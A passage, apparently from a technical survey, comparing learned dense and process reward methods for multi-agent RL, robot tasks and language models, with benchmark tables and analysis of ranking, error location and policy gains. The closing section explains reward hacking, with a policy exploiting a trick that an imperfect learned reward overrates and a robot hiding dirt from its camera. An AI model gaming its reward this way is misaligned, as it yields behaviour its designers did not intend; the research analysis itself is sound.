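Several differences between the methods make it hard to say what caused each gain. Every method collected its own episodes, so a team that won more often had more informative data for its reward model. The Q/V methods made extra updates to fit the state values. PPO on the terminal outcome discarded its battles after each round. The methods that learn from comparisons stored up to 8,192 pairs, so a rare win could influence the reward for many rounds, and some of the 12 points may come from this reuse. No run trained on the simulator's own step rewards, so the results don't show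 how close the learned rewards come to a good hand-written one.

The tests on SMACLite compared IMAP with three methods that redistribute a numerical return over time or among agents. IMAP had the highest average return on two of the three maps. On the third, with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, TAR² scored 19.91 and IMAP 19.75. The gap between IMAP and TAR² was smaller than the variation between seeds on all three maps. Learning a dense reward made a large difference, since PPO trained on the terminal outcome scored 8.45 on the third map.

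### Better rankings do not explain the gains

The Q/V model might produce better policies because it ranks episodes more accurately. Bui and colleagues compared the two models' ranking accuracy on 2,000 new pairs for each of three tasks, drawn from episodes by both kinds of policy. In Hopper, the Q/V model ranked 89.1 per cent of the pairs correctly and the explicit model 81.2 per cent. In Protoss 5 versus 5, the figures were 85.7 and 84.1 per cent.

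These differences in accuracy don't match the results of training. In Hopper, the Q/V model was 8 points more accurate, but the two rewards led to the same return when the agents shared an advantage. In Protoss 5 versus 5, accuracy differed by less than 2 points, but the win rate rose from 27.0 to 43.5 per cent. Two rewards can rank episodes about equally well and still divide the credit among the steps very differently, as in the key-and-door game.

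In Protoss 5 versus 5, the Q/V model ranked 85.7 per cent of episode pairs correctly but was poorly calibrated, meaning that the gaps between its scores were a poor guide to how often it was right. Its average Bradley–Terry loss was 0.618, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A model with the same accuracy that assigned every pair a confidence of 85.7 per cent would have a loss of 0.41.

### Changing an agent's credit but not the team's reward

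Benchmarks can't show whether an agent's local credit is correct, because many other things affect the win rate. Bui and colleagues therefore built a small relay task in which they could calculate every gradient exactly. Two agents take turns making four decisions. A random cue determines which of two actions is right each time, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if all four are right.

One experiment changed the agents' values in ten trained models without further training. The changes cancelled out in the team's value, as in the earlier example of a scout that opens a gate for a runner. The team's reward and both fitting losses therefore stayed the same, but each agent's own advantage could change.

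The effect depends on which values change. Shifting only the action values alters the compatibility error, the gap between an agent's state value and the average value of its actions. Shifting the action and state values together leaves that error alone but alters the gap between the agent's state value and the central critic. In the exact identity for the gradient error, the compatibility error has weight $\lambda$ and the gap to the critic has weight $1-\lambda$. With the same shifts, the two effects should therefore differ in size by a factor of

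$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19.$$

The average changes in the gradient were 0.11496 and 0.00605 on the same scale, a ratio of 19.0. Since this ratio follows from the algebra, the match confirms the derivation and the code. It doesn't show that compatibility errors do 19 times as much harm in practice, because training may produce the two kinds of error in different amounts. The gradient bound for full returns also held in the relay, where the actual error across 440 saved models was never more than 26 per cent of the bound.

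A further test measured how large a shift must be to reverse an agent team's learning. Four agents each made one yes-or-no decision, and the outcome was an AND/OR combination of their choices. Before any shift, the local gradients pointed towards a higher chance of success in all 180 cases with a fitted model. Bui and colleagues then added shifts that again cancelled in the team's value, and the gradients pointed the wrong way in 122 of 480 cases. Nearly all the reversals needed a shift at least twice the full range of the model's own values. At a shift equal to that range, only 3 of 60 cases reversed.

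The theoretical conditions that guarantee a correct direction were much stricter than these results required. They held in only 6 of the 180 cases, even when the researchers used the true outcome to calibrate the model. An agent can thus learn in the right direction when the theorems don't guarantee it, but these tasks are far smaller than a StarCraft battle.

### Learning from stored battles

O-MAPL, the earlier method that fits a team's values to a fixed set of comparisons, is tested differently because it can't collect new episodes. Bui and colleagues had no human labels for team games, so they made two kinds of artificial ones. For the first, they preferred whichever trajectory came from the better-quality data set, such as "expert" over "medium". This rule ignores how well the team did in each trajectory, so a bad one from an expert team still ranks above a good one from a medium team.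 For the StarCraft tasks, they also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to compare how two battles ended. The prompt listed each side's remaining health and deaths, and the length of the battle. Labelling 2,000 pairs for each of 19 tasks cost about $42.

The table gives win rates for Protoss 10 versus 10 under both kinds of label, and returns for Hopper under the rule.

| Method | Protoss, rule | Protoss, GPT-4o | Hopper |
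|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred trajectories | 38.7% | 46.3% | 808 |
| Separate preference learning for each agent | 28.5% | 41.0% | 782 |
| Explicit reward, then policy training | 40.6% | 52.5% | 890 |
| Q/V rewards with a plain sum over agents | 47.9% | 57.0% | 847 |
| O-MAPL | 53.7% | 61.1% | 1,114 |

With rule-based labels, O-MAPL had the highest win rate on 16 of the 19 StarCraft tasks and tied on one. On average it beat the plain sum by 2.6 points and the explicit reward by about 11. Most of the reported standard deviations are near 20 points, and each method had only four seeds, so the pattern across tasks is better evidence than any single result. In all six battles with 20 or more units on each side, the explicit reward did worse than imitating the preferred trajectories. Evidently, the errors introduced by learning a reward model and then training a policy on it can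 outweigh the benefit of having one.

GPT-4o's labels raised O-MAPL's win rate on 18 of the 19 tasks. They also improved plain imitation on every task, which suggests that part of the benefit came from choosing better battles to copy. A judge given the remaining health can distinguish a narrow win from an easy one, while the rule-based labels depend only on where each battle came from.

O-MAPL's 53.7 per cent in Protoss 10 versus 10 is well above IMAP's 33.6, but O-MAPL learned from data that included expert play, while IMAP had to discover how to win on its own. O-MAPL did not always outperform its training data. In Hopper, it achieved a return of 1,114 after training on stored trajectories that averaged 1,354.

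All these labels compare whole teams. *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) also asks a language model to compare the contributions of individual agents, which adds information that team comparisons can't provide. In the scout-and-runner example, a label that ranks the scout's contribution higher would rule out the reward model that gave the scout's credit to the runner. *DPM* reports significant gains over its baselines in StarCraft battles with sparse rewards. However, the language model's judgement determines how credit is split between agents, and the result of a battle doesn't directly test that judgement.

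The two kinds of label can also conflict, for instance when an agent plays badly on a winning team. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*. They train a model to predict preferences for several agents, then use it to learn from both good and bad segments. They report substantial improvements on StarCraft data where team and individual preferences disagree.

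### Preferences compared with subgoals

Designers who can list the stages of a task may not need to infer progress from comparisons. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on simulated robot arms. A program reports when the robot completes each subgoal, such as putting a kettle on a tray. The value function learns a separate value for every subgoal, and the policy maximises a weighted sum of the values for unfinished ones. Including later subgoals matters because a robot trained only on the current one put the kettle where it left no room for a mug, then knocked the kettle off the counter when it tried to add the mug.

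The competing preference-based method learned an explicit reward for each state from comparisons of successful and failed episodes. Saxena and colleagues tried other ways to rank the episodes, including adding up an expert's state values, but found ranking by success or failure the most reliable. They also gave this method 100 extra trajectories from early, middle and late stages of training a successful policy, which brought the average total to about 500. Without examples of failure, the reward model couldn't identify a failing attempt. During training, the program updated the reward every 5,000 steps and applied the new version to all stored experience.

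VADAR did better than this preference reward across the benchmarks. On the hardest kitchen tasks, it was the only method to converge at loading a dishwasher, and it succeeded almost twice as often at putting a pan in the sink with a sponge on top as the next-best method, which used subgoals rather than preferences.

That comparison gives VADAR an advantage, because the preference method had no information about the subgoals. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained a separate preference reward for each subgoal and combined them using VADAR's weights. This version still did worse than VADAR on all four tasks tested. On the pan task it learned faster at first, but its final performance was lower. On two other kitchen tasks it never improved on its starting policy, which was trained to imitate demonstrations.

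The team suspects that small errors in the learned rewards add up over a long task. But the preference version's poor results may owe as much to its single value function as to the preferences. That version combined its subgoal rewards into one number before training the value function, whereas VADAR learns a value for each subgoal. When the team combined the exact subgoal rewards in the same way, training also failed on the harder kitchen tasks. The experiments used only explicit preference rewards, so it is unknown whether Q/V residuals would have done better.

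Another experiment tested VADAR's value function with a fixed policy. The policy proposed four sequences of actions, and the program chose the one with the highest value. On a task that involves assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it, this raised the success rate from 32 to 77 per cent. A value function trained only on the final outcome raised it to 44 per cent.

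## Experiments with language models

VADAR used its value function to choose among four proposed action sequences, without changing the policy. Researchers often test reward models for language in the same way because it takes far less compute than training a new policy. But a reward model can pick good answers without identifying the steps that made them good, so later experiments also check whether it can find a mistake and whether a policy trained on its rewards improves.

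### Three tests of a step reward

We can divide a response into steps in several ways. If each token is an action, a solution to a competition problem has thousands of steps, and few of them mean much alone. Many methods therefore sum the token rewards over a larger unit, which in mathematics is usually a paragraph of the solution. For an agent that uses tools, Zhang treats the whole response at each turn as one action, which leaves the problems of finding which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within it.

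In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes N answers to each question and the reward model picks one. The score is the share of questions where the chosen answer is correct. This tests only how the reward model ranks finished answers, so a reward that put all the credit on the last word could get a perfect score.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a separate ability, locating errors. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and asked experts with doctoral-level training to mark the first wrong step, if there was one. The experts did not judge later steps, because it is hard to say whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is correct. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed, and discarded about 30 per cent. A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on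 correct ones, so a model that never reports an error scores 0. A model that accepts 80 per cent of the correct solutions and finds the first error in 25 per cent of the flawed ones scores 38.

Finding errors also differs from predicting success. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5 per cent of grade-school solutions with the right final answer, and in 51.8 per cent of such solutions to the hardest olympiad problems. If a model usually recovers from a certain kind of error, making one barely lowers its chance of success, so an accurate value function would show little drop at a step that an expert marks as wrong.

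The third test is to train a policy on the rewards and measure how many problems it solves. This test is closest to the purpose of a dense reward, but its result also depends on the training algorithm, the choice of questions and how often the reward model is retrained.

### Choosing among finished answers

Yuan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test their implicit process reward model, which uses the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities. They took about 33,000 mathematics questions, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta) and graded only the final answers. They then used the trained model to select from 4, 16 or 64 answers to each problem from the MATH benchmark, scoring each answer by its lowest step reward. The answers came from three models of different strengths, including the one that had generated the training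 solutions.

The main baseline was Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that label each step using sampled completions. Ten steps with eight completions each require 80 completions per question. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models that generated solutions and the three values of N.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, one answer per question | 39.1% |
| Log-probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no reward training | 45.8% |
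| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same questions | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Best of six publicly available reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward, DPO loss | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training, and chose slightly worse answers. The table also shows that this test is undemanding, since an existing model's log-probabilities, without any reward training, achieve more than half of the improvement from 39.1 to 50.4 per cent.

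Choosing from more answers did not always help. When the weakest model generated the answers, the DPO version improved from 18.6 per cent with 4 answers to 28.8 per cent with 64. With the strongest model, the cross-entropy version fell from 70.6 to 67.2 per cent. A larger set contains more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that the reward model scores too highly.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Its accuracy, averaged over nine results, was 50.1 per cent, no better than before. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and another training method might have worked.

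The reward models were also tested on solving problems themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2 per cent of the problems before reward training, but only 25.8 per cent after training with DPO and 28.6 per cent after training with cross-entropy. The one version that improved, to 46.6 per cent, was the worst at choosing answers. The ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to an answer can rank answers well even if one of the models has become poor at writing them, so a separate policy has to learn from the reward.

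### Updating the reward while the policy trains

As a policy trains, it soon produces answers unlike those its reward model learned from. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) therefore train the two together in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. In their method, PRIME, the policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. The log-ratios between the reward and reference models, which supply the dense rewards, are then zero, so at first the policy learns only from outcomes.

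In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and a program checks them. Questions that are too easy or too hard are discarded. The reward model gives each token a log-ratio reward and is then trained for one step, with the cross-entropy loss, to predict the outcomes. A clipped PPO update trains the policy on the sum of two advantages. The first is the answer's outcome minus the average outcome of the other three answers (RLOO). The second is the sum of the token rewards from the current token to the end of the answer.

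After 240 rounds, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 per cent for RLOO trained on outcome rewards alone. Both started from 28.8 per cent. PRIME had already reached 36.8 per cent after 80 rounds, so it learned about three times as fast by this measure. It reached 43.9 per cent after 592 rounds, but the outcome-only run stopped at 240, so the gap at 592 rounds is unknown.

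Adding the token rewards raised the average score across the seven benchmarks by 4.1 points with RLOO, 3.6 with PPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE (the simplest policy-gradient method) and 1.7 with GRPO. One benchmark has only 30 problems, so solving one more of them raises the average by about half a point.

Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of updating the reward model. They trained one in advance on 500,000 additional solutions. When they froze it, its accuracy started high and fell steadily as the policy changed, while the accuracy of the updated models rose. Even with updates, the model trained in advance led to worse policies than a reward model that started as a copy of the policy. They suspect the copy works better because it learns only from the policy's own answers. Updating the reward model before scoring each batch of answers, instead of afterwards, made it more accurate but left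 the policy's training results about the same.

They also compared two uses of the same reward model. Let $r_o$ be the outcome, $\hat r(y)$ the learned total for the whole answer and $v_t$ the running sum of token rewards before token $t$. With no discount, the advantages are

$$A_t^{\text{baseline}}=r_o-v_t, \qquad A_t^{\text{reward}}=r_o+\sum_{s\ge t}\hat r_s=r_o+\hat r(y)-v_t.$$

REINFORCE averaged 36.0 per cent on outcomes alone, 36.6 with the running sum $v_t$ as a baseline and 37.8 with the token rewards. Cui and colleagues conclude that such models work better as rewards than as value functions. But the formulas for the last two methods differ only by $\hat r(y)$, a graded score for the whole answer that is the same for every token. Subtracting $v_t$ does not change the average policy gradient, because $v_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$. Dividing the reward among tokens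 can therefore reduce noise in this set-up, but it can't change the average direction of learning. Adding $\hat r(y)$ produced the rise from 36.6 to 37.8, which is two-thirds of the small total gain.

PRIME also worked without the initial fine-tuning. Training directly from a base model was much faster, but progress levelled off after about 50 rounds, perhaps because the answers became less varied.

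### Agents that act over many turns

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that take many turns. Their method, iStar, pairs successful episodes with failed ones on the same task and trains the reward model with the DPO loss on whole trajectories. The reference policy is the most recent version of the agent, so an action gets a positive reward if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the agent that took it did.

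The program standardises these step rewards across all the actions in a group of episodes, which gives each action a step advantage. It then adds $\alpha$ times the step advantage to the episode's outcome advantage, so $A=A^{\text{episode}}+\alpha A^{\text{step}}$. A useful action in a failed episode can thus have a less negative advantage than the other actions in that episode.

The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on two tasks that have a clear measure of success. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shopping site for an item that matches an instruction. In VisualSokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds.

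| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO, outcomes only | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not tested |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The gain over plain RLOO is 9 points in WebShop and 5 in VisualSokoban. The lead over GiGPO in WebShop is smaller than the variation between seeds. GiGPO relies on different episodes reaching the same state, which happens often on a shopping site but rarely in a conversation.

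Liu and colleagues tested conversation with SOTOPIA, in which two language models with private goals talk to each other and GPT-4o rates how well each achieves its goal, from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, iStar raised the rating of a Llama model from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. They report these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as 14 and 48 per cent, but they are about 2 and 7 per cent. The smaller gain is also close to the variation between seeds.

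A comparison with one seed tested rewards for single tokens against rewards for whole actions. In WebShop, RLOO alone succeeded 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent with token-level rewards and 89.1 per cent with rewards for whole actions. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave only 81.3 per cent. In VisualSokoban, the game's own step rewards helped less than the learned ones, with success rates of 87.5 and 93.0 per cent respectively.

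Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of whole actions to lower noise. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also favours rewards for whole turns and notes that token-level implicit rewards often generalise poorly. But a reward for each turn does not settle how to divide credit between turns. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, object that DPO on whole trajectories gives every action the same supervision. They match similar states in a good and a bad trajectory and apply the loss to each pair of actions taken in those states. This method still assumes that the action from the better trajectory was better.

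### Training every prefix on the final outcome

Gao and colleagues tested their remedy for poorly determined token rewards on four small models: Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, and two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. As described earlier, their reward model, IPVRM, learns to predict the final outcome from the average log-ratio after each token $t$:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}.$$

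The loss for each prefix is $-\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)$ if the answer was correct and $-\log[1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m)]$ if it was wrong. The margin $m$ pushes the two groups apart. With the paper's settings of $\beta=10$ and $m=5$, a prefix reaches the upper margin when its tokens are on average about 1.65 times as likely under the reward model as under the reference model.

The reward for a step is the running sum after it minus the running sum before it, not divided by length. For one token, this is again the log-ratio. IPVRM therefore keeps the reward formula that Yuan and colleagues used and changes only how the model is trained.

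At the start of training, the new loss pushes harder on earlier tokens. Token $i$ belongs to every prefix that ends at or after it, so its push is proportional to $\sum_{t=i}^{T}1/t$. In a 1,000-token answer, this sum is about 7.5 for the first token, 0.7 for the 500th and 0.001 for the last. As in the key-and-door game, the pushes largely cancel on any opening that a correct and a wrong answer share, so finding the mistake still requires many overlapping answers or a network that generalises well.

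The team sampled five answers to each question from a fine-tuned model. They kept the questions that had both correct and wrong answers, and used one of each per question. The table compares the implicit process reward model from Yuan and colleagues with IPVRM. Best-of-N results are averages over two mathematics benchmarks and three values of N.

| Base model | Best-of-N, implicit | Best-of-N, IPVRM | ProcessBench F1, implicit | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM |
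|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

A method can rank answers well but still assign credit to individual steps poorly. On three of the four models, the two methods choose answers almost equally well, but IPVRM's F1 for locating errors is 3 to 8 points higher. On Qwen3-0.6B, the F1 gap is nearly 14 points, and rewards trained with DPO score 27.8, also far below IPVRM.

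Part of this gap may come from the format of the text. The training answers marked their steps with tags such as "ASSESS" and "ADVANCE", while ProcessBench uses ordinary paragraphs, so the test also measures how well a reward model handles an unfamiliar layout. F1 also depends on how steps are scored. The figures above use only the tokens within each step. When Gao and colleagues used the running sum from the start of the answer, as earlier work did, F1 on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 39.1 to 32.1 for IPVRM and from 25.4 to 23.8 for the implicit model.

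An explicit reward model did nearly as well as IPVRM. Q-RM, from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, scored 38.2 on ProcessBench with Qwen3-0.6B and 45.3 with Qwen3-8B, within a point of IPVRM in both cases. With Qwen3-8B, it was also the best at choosing answers, scoring 47.3. IPVRM clearly beat Q-RM only on Llama-3.2-1B, with an F1 score of 34.0 against 27.3.

Ranking answers and locating errors are different skills, and a small change to the loss can improve one while worsening the other. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to later prefixes on Qwen3-0.6B, best-of-N accuracy on MATH rose from 45.2 to 46.5 per cent, but F1 for locating errors fell from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving more weight to earlier prefixes lowered accuracy to 43.1 per cent and raised F1 to 40.1. The end of an answer gives more evidence of whether it is correct, but an error has to be detected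 near where it occurs.

The step rewards were much weaker predictors than the F1 scores suggest. The team cut solutions at random points, tried the five likeliest next tokens and let the policy finish each version once. Across 2,500 versions, the correlation between a token's reward and eventual success was 0.02, about the same as its standard error. But a single token rarely determines whether a solution succeeds. If tokens typically changed the chance of success by one percentage point, even a perfect reward would have a correlation of only about 0.02 with the result, so this test can't distinguish good token rewards from useless ones. The running score, which includes all the earlier tokens, ranked a successful version above a failed one 64 per cent of the time.

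### What the trained policies gained

The full training method, DistRL, adds IPVRM's advantages to the usual outcome advantages. It also updates the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy did not choose, using their log-ratio rewards, so it needs no extra answers. This adds few tokens, because an average of only 1.33 per position meet the inclusion threshold, a probability of at least 0.1. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem.

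| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, outcomes only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

On Qwen3-8B, the full method beats outcome-only training by 4.2 points and PRIME by 3.3. On the Llama models, it beats outcome-only training by only about half a point, and PRIME does worse than outcome-only training. The team did not repeat the runs with different seeds, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

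Larger gains in locating errors did not bring proportionally larger gains in policy accuracy. IPVRM located errors better than DPO rewards did, with F1 higher by 11.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 3.2 points on Qwen3-8B. After GRPO training, policies that used IPVRM rewards were more accurate than those that used DPO rewards by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 2.0 points on the larger one.

Some of the gain also comes from correcting for the imbalance between correct and wrong answers. When most answers to a question are correct, an updated reward model can lower its loss by classifying them all as correct. Gao and colleagues counter this by giving the rarer outcome more weight and adjusting the decision threshold to each question's success rate. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct, a correct one gets a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. Without these corrections, the reward model for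 Llama-3.2-1B soon did no better than chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model.

On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL averaged 14.7 with the older implicit reward, 15.4 with IPVRM before the data were balanced, and 16.7 after. Of the 2-point gain, 0.7 came from the prefix loss and 1.3 from balancing the data. The gain from updating unchosen tokens doesn't increase with the quality of the reward either. On this model, it was 1.4 points with the older implicit reward but only 0.4 with IPVRM, although Gao and colleagues argue that such updates work best when the reward is reliable.

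### The case for outcomes alone

The best-known success of outcome-only training is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its developers used GRPO with a reward for the correct answer, a small reward for the format, and no process reward model. They suggested that checkable answers supply enough signal, and that step rewards give the policy something else to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly argues that a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to cheat, while a learned step reward can be biased or badly calibrated.

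Outcome-only training also doesn't need to run a second language model, so that computation could be used to sample more answers per question. PRIME and IPVRM were compared with outcome-only training that used four answers per question, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Sampling more answers averages out more of the noise that dense rewards are meant to reduce, so the gains from dense rewards might shrink with more answers per question.

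Oh and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer rewards flawed solutions that happen to end correctly. On the hardest ProcessBench problems, half of the solutions with correct final answers are flawed. Implicit rewards do not remove this problem, because models learn them from the same outcomes.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) offers a compromise that needs no separate reward model. It measures growing confidence by the log-ratio between the current policy and a reference model, then rewards that confidence if the answer is correct and penalizes it if the answer is wrong.

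### The case for labelled steps

People can label a step as flawed even when the final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues found that publicly available process reward models, most of them trained on automatic labels, did poorly on problems harder than those in the MATH benchmark. A model they trained on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, did better, as did general language models asked to criticise each step. Math-Shepherd's labels may therefore have failed to improve the implicit reward because they were generated automatically, rather than because step labels in general don't help.

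Human labels are expensive, however, and they apply to answers from an old policy. Relabelling after each round would be impractical. Cui and colleagues add that correctness is not always the right criterion, since a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach.

Some environments allow progress to be measured without human labels. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states during training and gives credit for changes in progress. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated everyday apps, the method had the highest completion rate at three model sizes, including on apps absent from training. It measures progress directly instead of inferring it from comparisons, but it requires checks that make sense for an unfinished task.

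### Longer tasks and larger models

Intermediate feedback matters more as tasks get longer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a policy needs more than 12 million attempts to succeed once. PRIME, iStar and IPVRM could not start learning on such a task, because they learn from the difference between successes and failures. The paper's method instead rewards the policy for reaching intermediate results that the designers specify. If the final answer is the only result specified, the method reduces to outcome-only training, which failed completely on the tasks tested.

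Long documents raise a similar problem, but there is no clear test of success. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) divides a document into segments and gives feedback on each one, so that a weak segment does not lower the reward for a good one. It reports that this consistently improves quality and reduces the number of samples needed.

The effect of model size is less clear. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, cites experiments in which smaller models benefited from rewards that changed in stages and from extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster with simpler dense rewards. In the IPVRM experiments, the largest model gained most from dense rewards, but it had only 8 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a base model with 32 billion parameters, which overtook the developer's instruction-tuned version within 16 rounds. PRIME can therefore train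 a larger model quickly, but this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from its token rewards.

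## Does the learned reward track the intended objective?

A gain on a benchmark shows that a learned reward helped on that benchmark. It doesn't show that the reward measures what its designers want. The two can come apart in four places:

- The labelling gap lies between the labels and the intention. A program that ranks cleaning robots by what their cameras see will prefer a robot that hides the dirt.
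- The fitting gap lies between the trajectory score and the labels. A score can rank the training episodes correctly and new ones wrongly.
- The credit gap lies between the step rewards and the trajectory score. The total can be right while the wrong step or agent gets the credit.
- The optimisation gap opens when a policy trains on the reward. The policy moves towards whatever scores highest, so an error that was rare in the data can become common in behaviour.

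Few of the experiments so far could reveal a gap between the labels and the intended objective, because researchers usually scored the trained policy on the same kind of outcome they had used to label its training data.

### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the fitting gap in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so only the formula for the reward differed. The explicit model's reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's hidden representation of the prompt and response, while the implicit model's reward is the log-ratio.

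This small difference changes what the models learn from a comparison. When an explicit model trains on one pair, it raises the reward of any response whose representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Representations tend to encode meaning, so the higher reward can extend to responses that use different words. An implicit model has to raise the probability of particular tokens, which leaves less probability for other tokens that could appear in the same place.

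Suppose a question has four possible one-word answers and a comparison prefers "Yes" to "No". If the representations stay fixed, a training step raises the model's raw score for "Yes", lowers its raw score for "No" by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. With a change of 1 and $\beta=1$, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio reward |
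|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.587 | +0.67 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.216 | −0.33 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.053 | −1.33 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.144 | −0.33 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen and now equals the reward for "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token responses and fixed representations. The implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

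With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance on paraphrases. In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training data ranked four ways of agreeing above four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time.

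The differences were smaller on ordinary data sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
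| Mathematics | New mathematics responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another data set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, and after training on mathematics their accuracy fell almost to chance. When the subject changed, they did as well or better. After training on chat they led by 10 points, a substantial gap that Razin and colleagues do not explain. The tie after training on mathematics means little because both kinds of model were close to chance.

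An implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to generate them. This is evidence against one explanation for the weakness of implicit models, which is that they may have to learn to solve a problem before they can check a solution. The explanation is based on the fact that raising the reward of a correct answer also raises the probability of writing it. Razin and colleagues tested it with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route.

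A model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\delta=\beta$. A model that writes a correct route once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to score every correct route above every wrong one while still writing a correct route less than three times in a billion.

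These tests ranked whole responses, so they don't measure the credit gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the same dependence on wording hurts implicit step rewards when the format of a solution changes, as it does between their training data and ProcessBench. The argument applies less directly to the Q/V residuals in IMAP because those values are not probabilities, so raising one action's value doesn't force down the values of the others.

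### How a small error becomes a bad policy

A learned reward can have low error on held-out data and still produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a policy that performs very badly.

Suppose 99 per cent of the training responses are ordinary attempts with a true reward of 0.5, and 1 per cent use a trick with a true reward of 0. The fitted reward is correct for the ordinary attempts but gives the trick a reward of 1, so its average error on the training data is only 0.01. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will always use the trick and get a true reward of 0. The average error rises from 0.01 to 1 because this policy uses the trick a hundred times as often as it appears in the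 training data. The coverage coefficients measure this mismatch.

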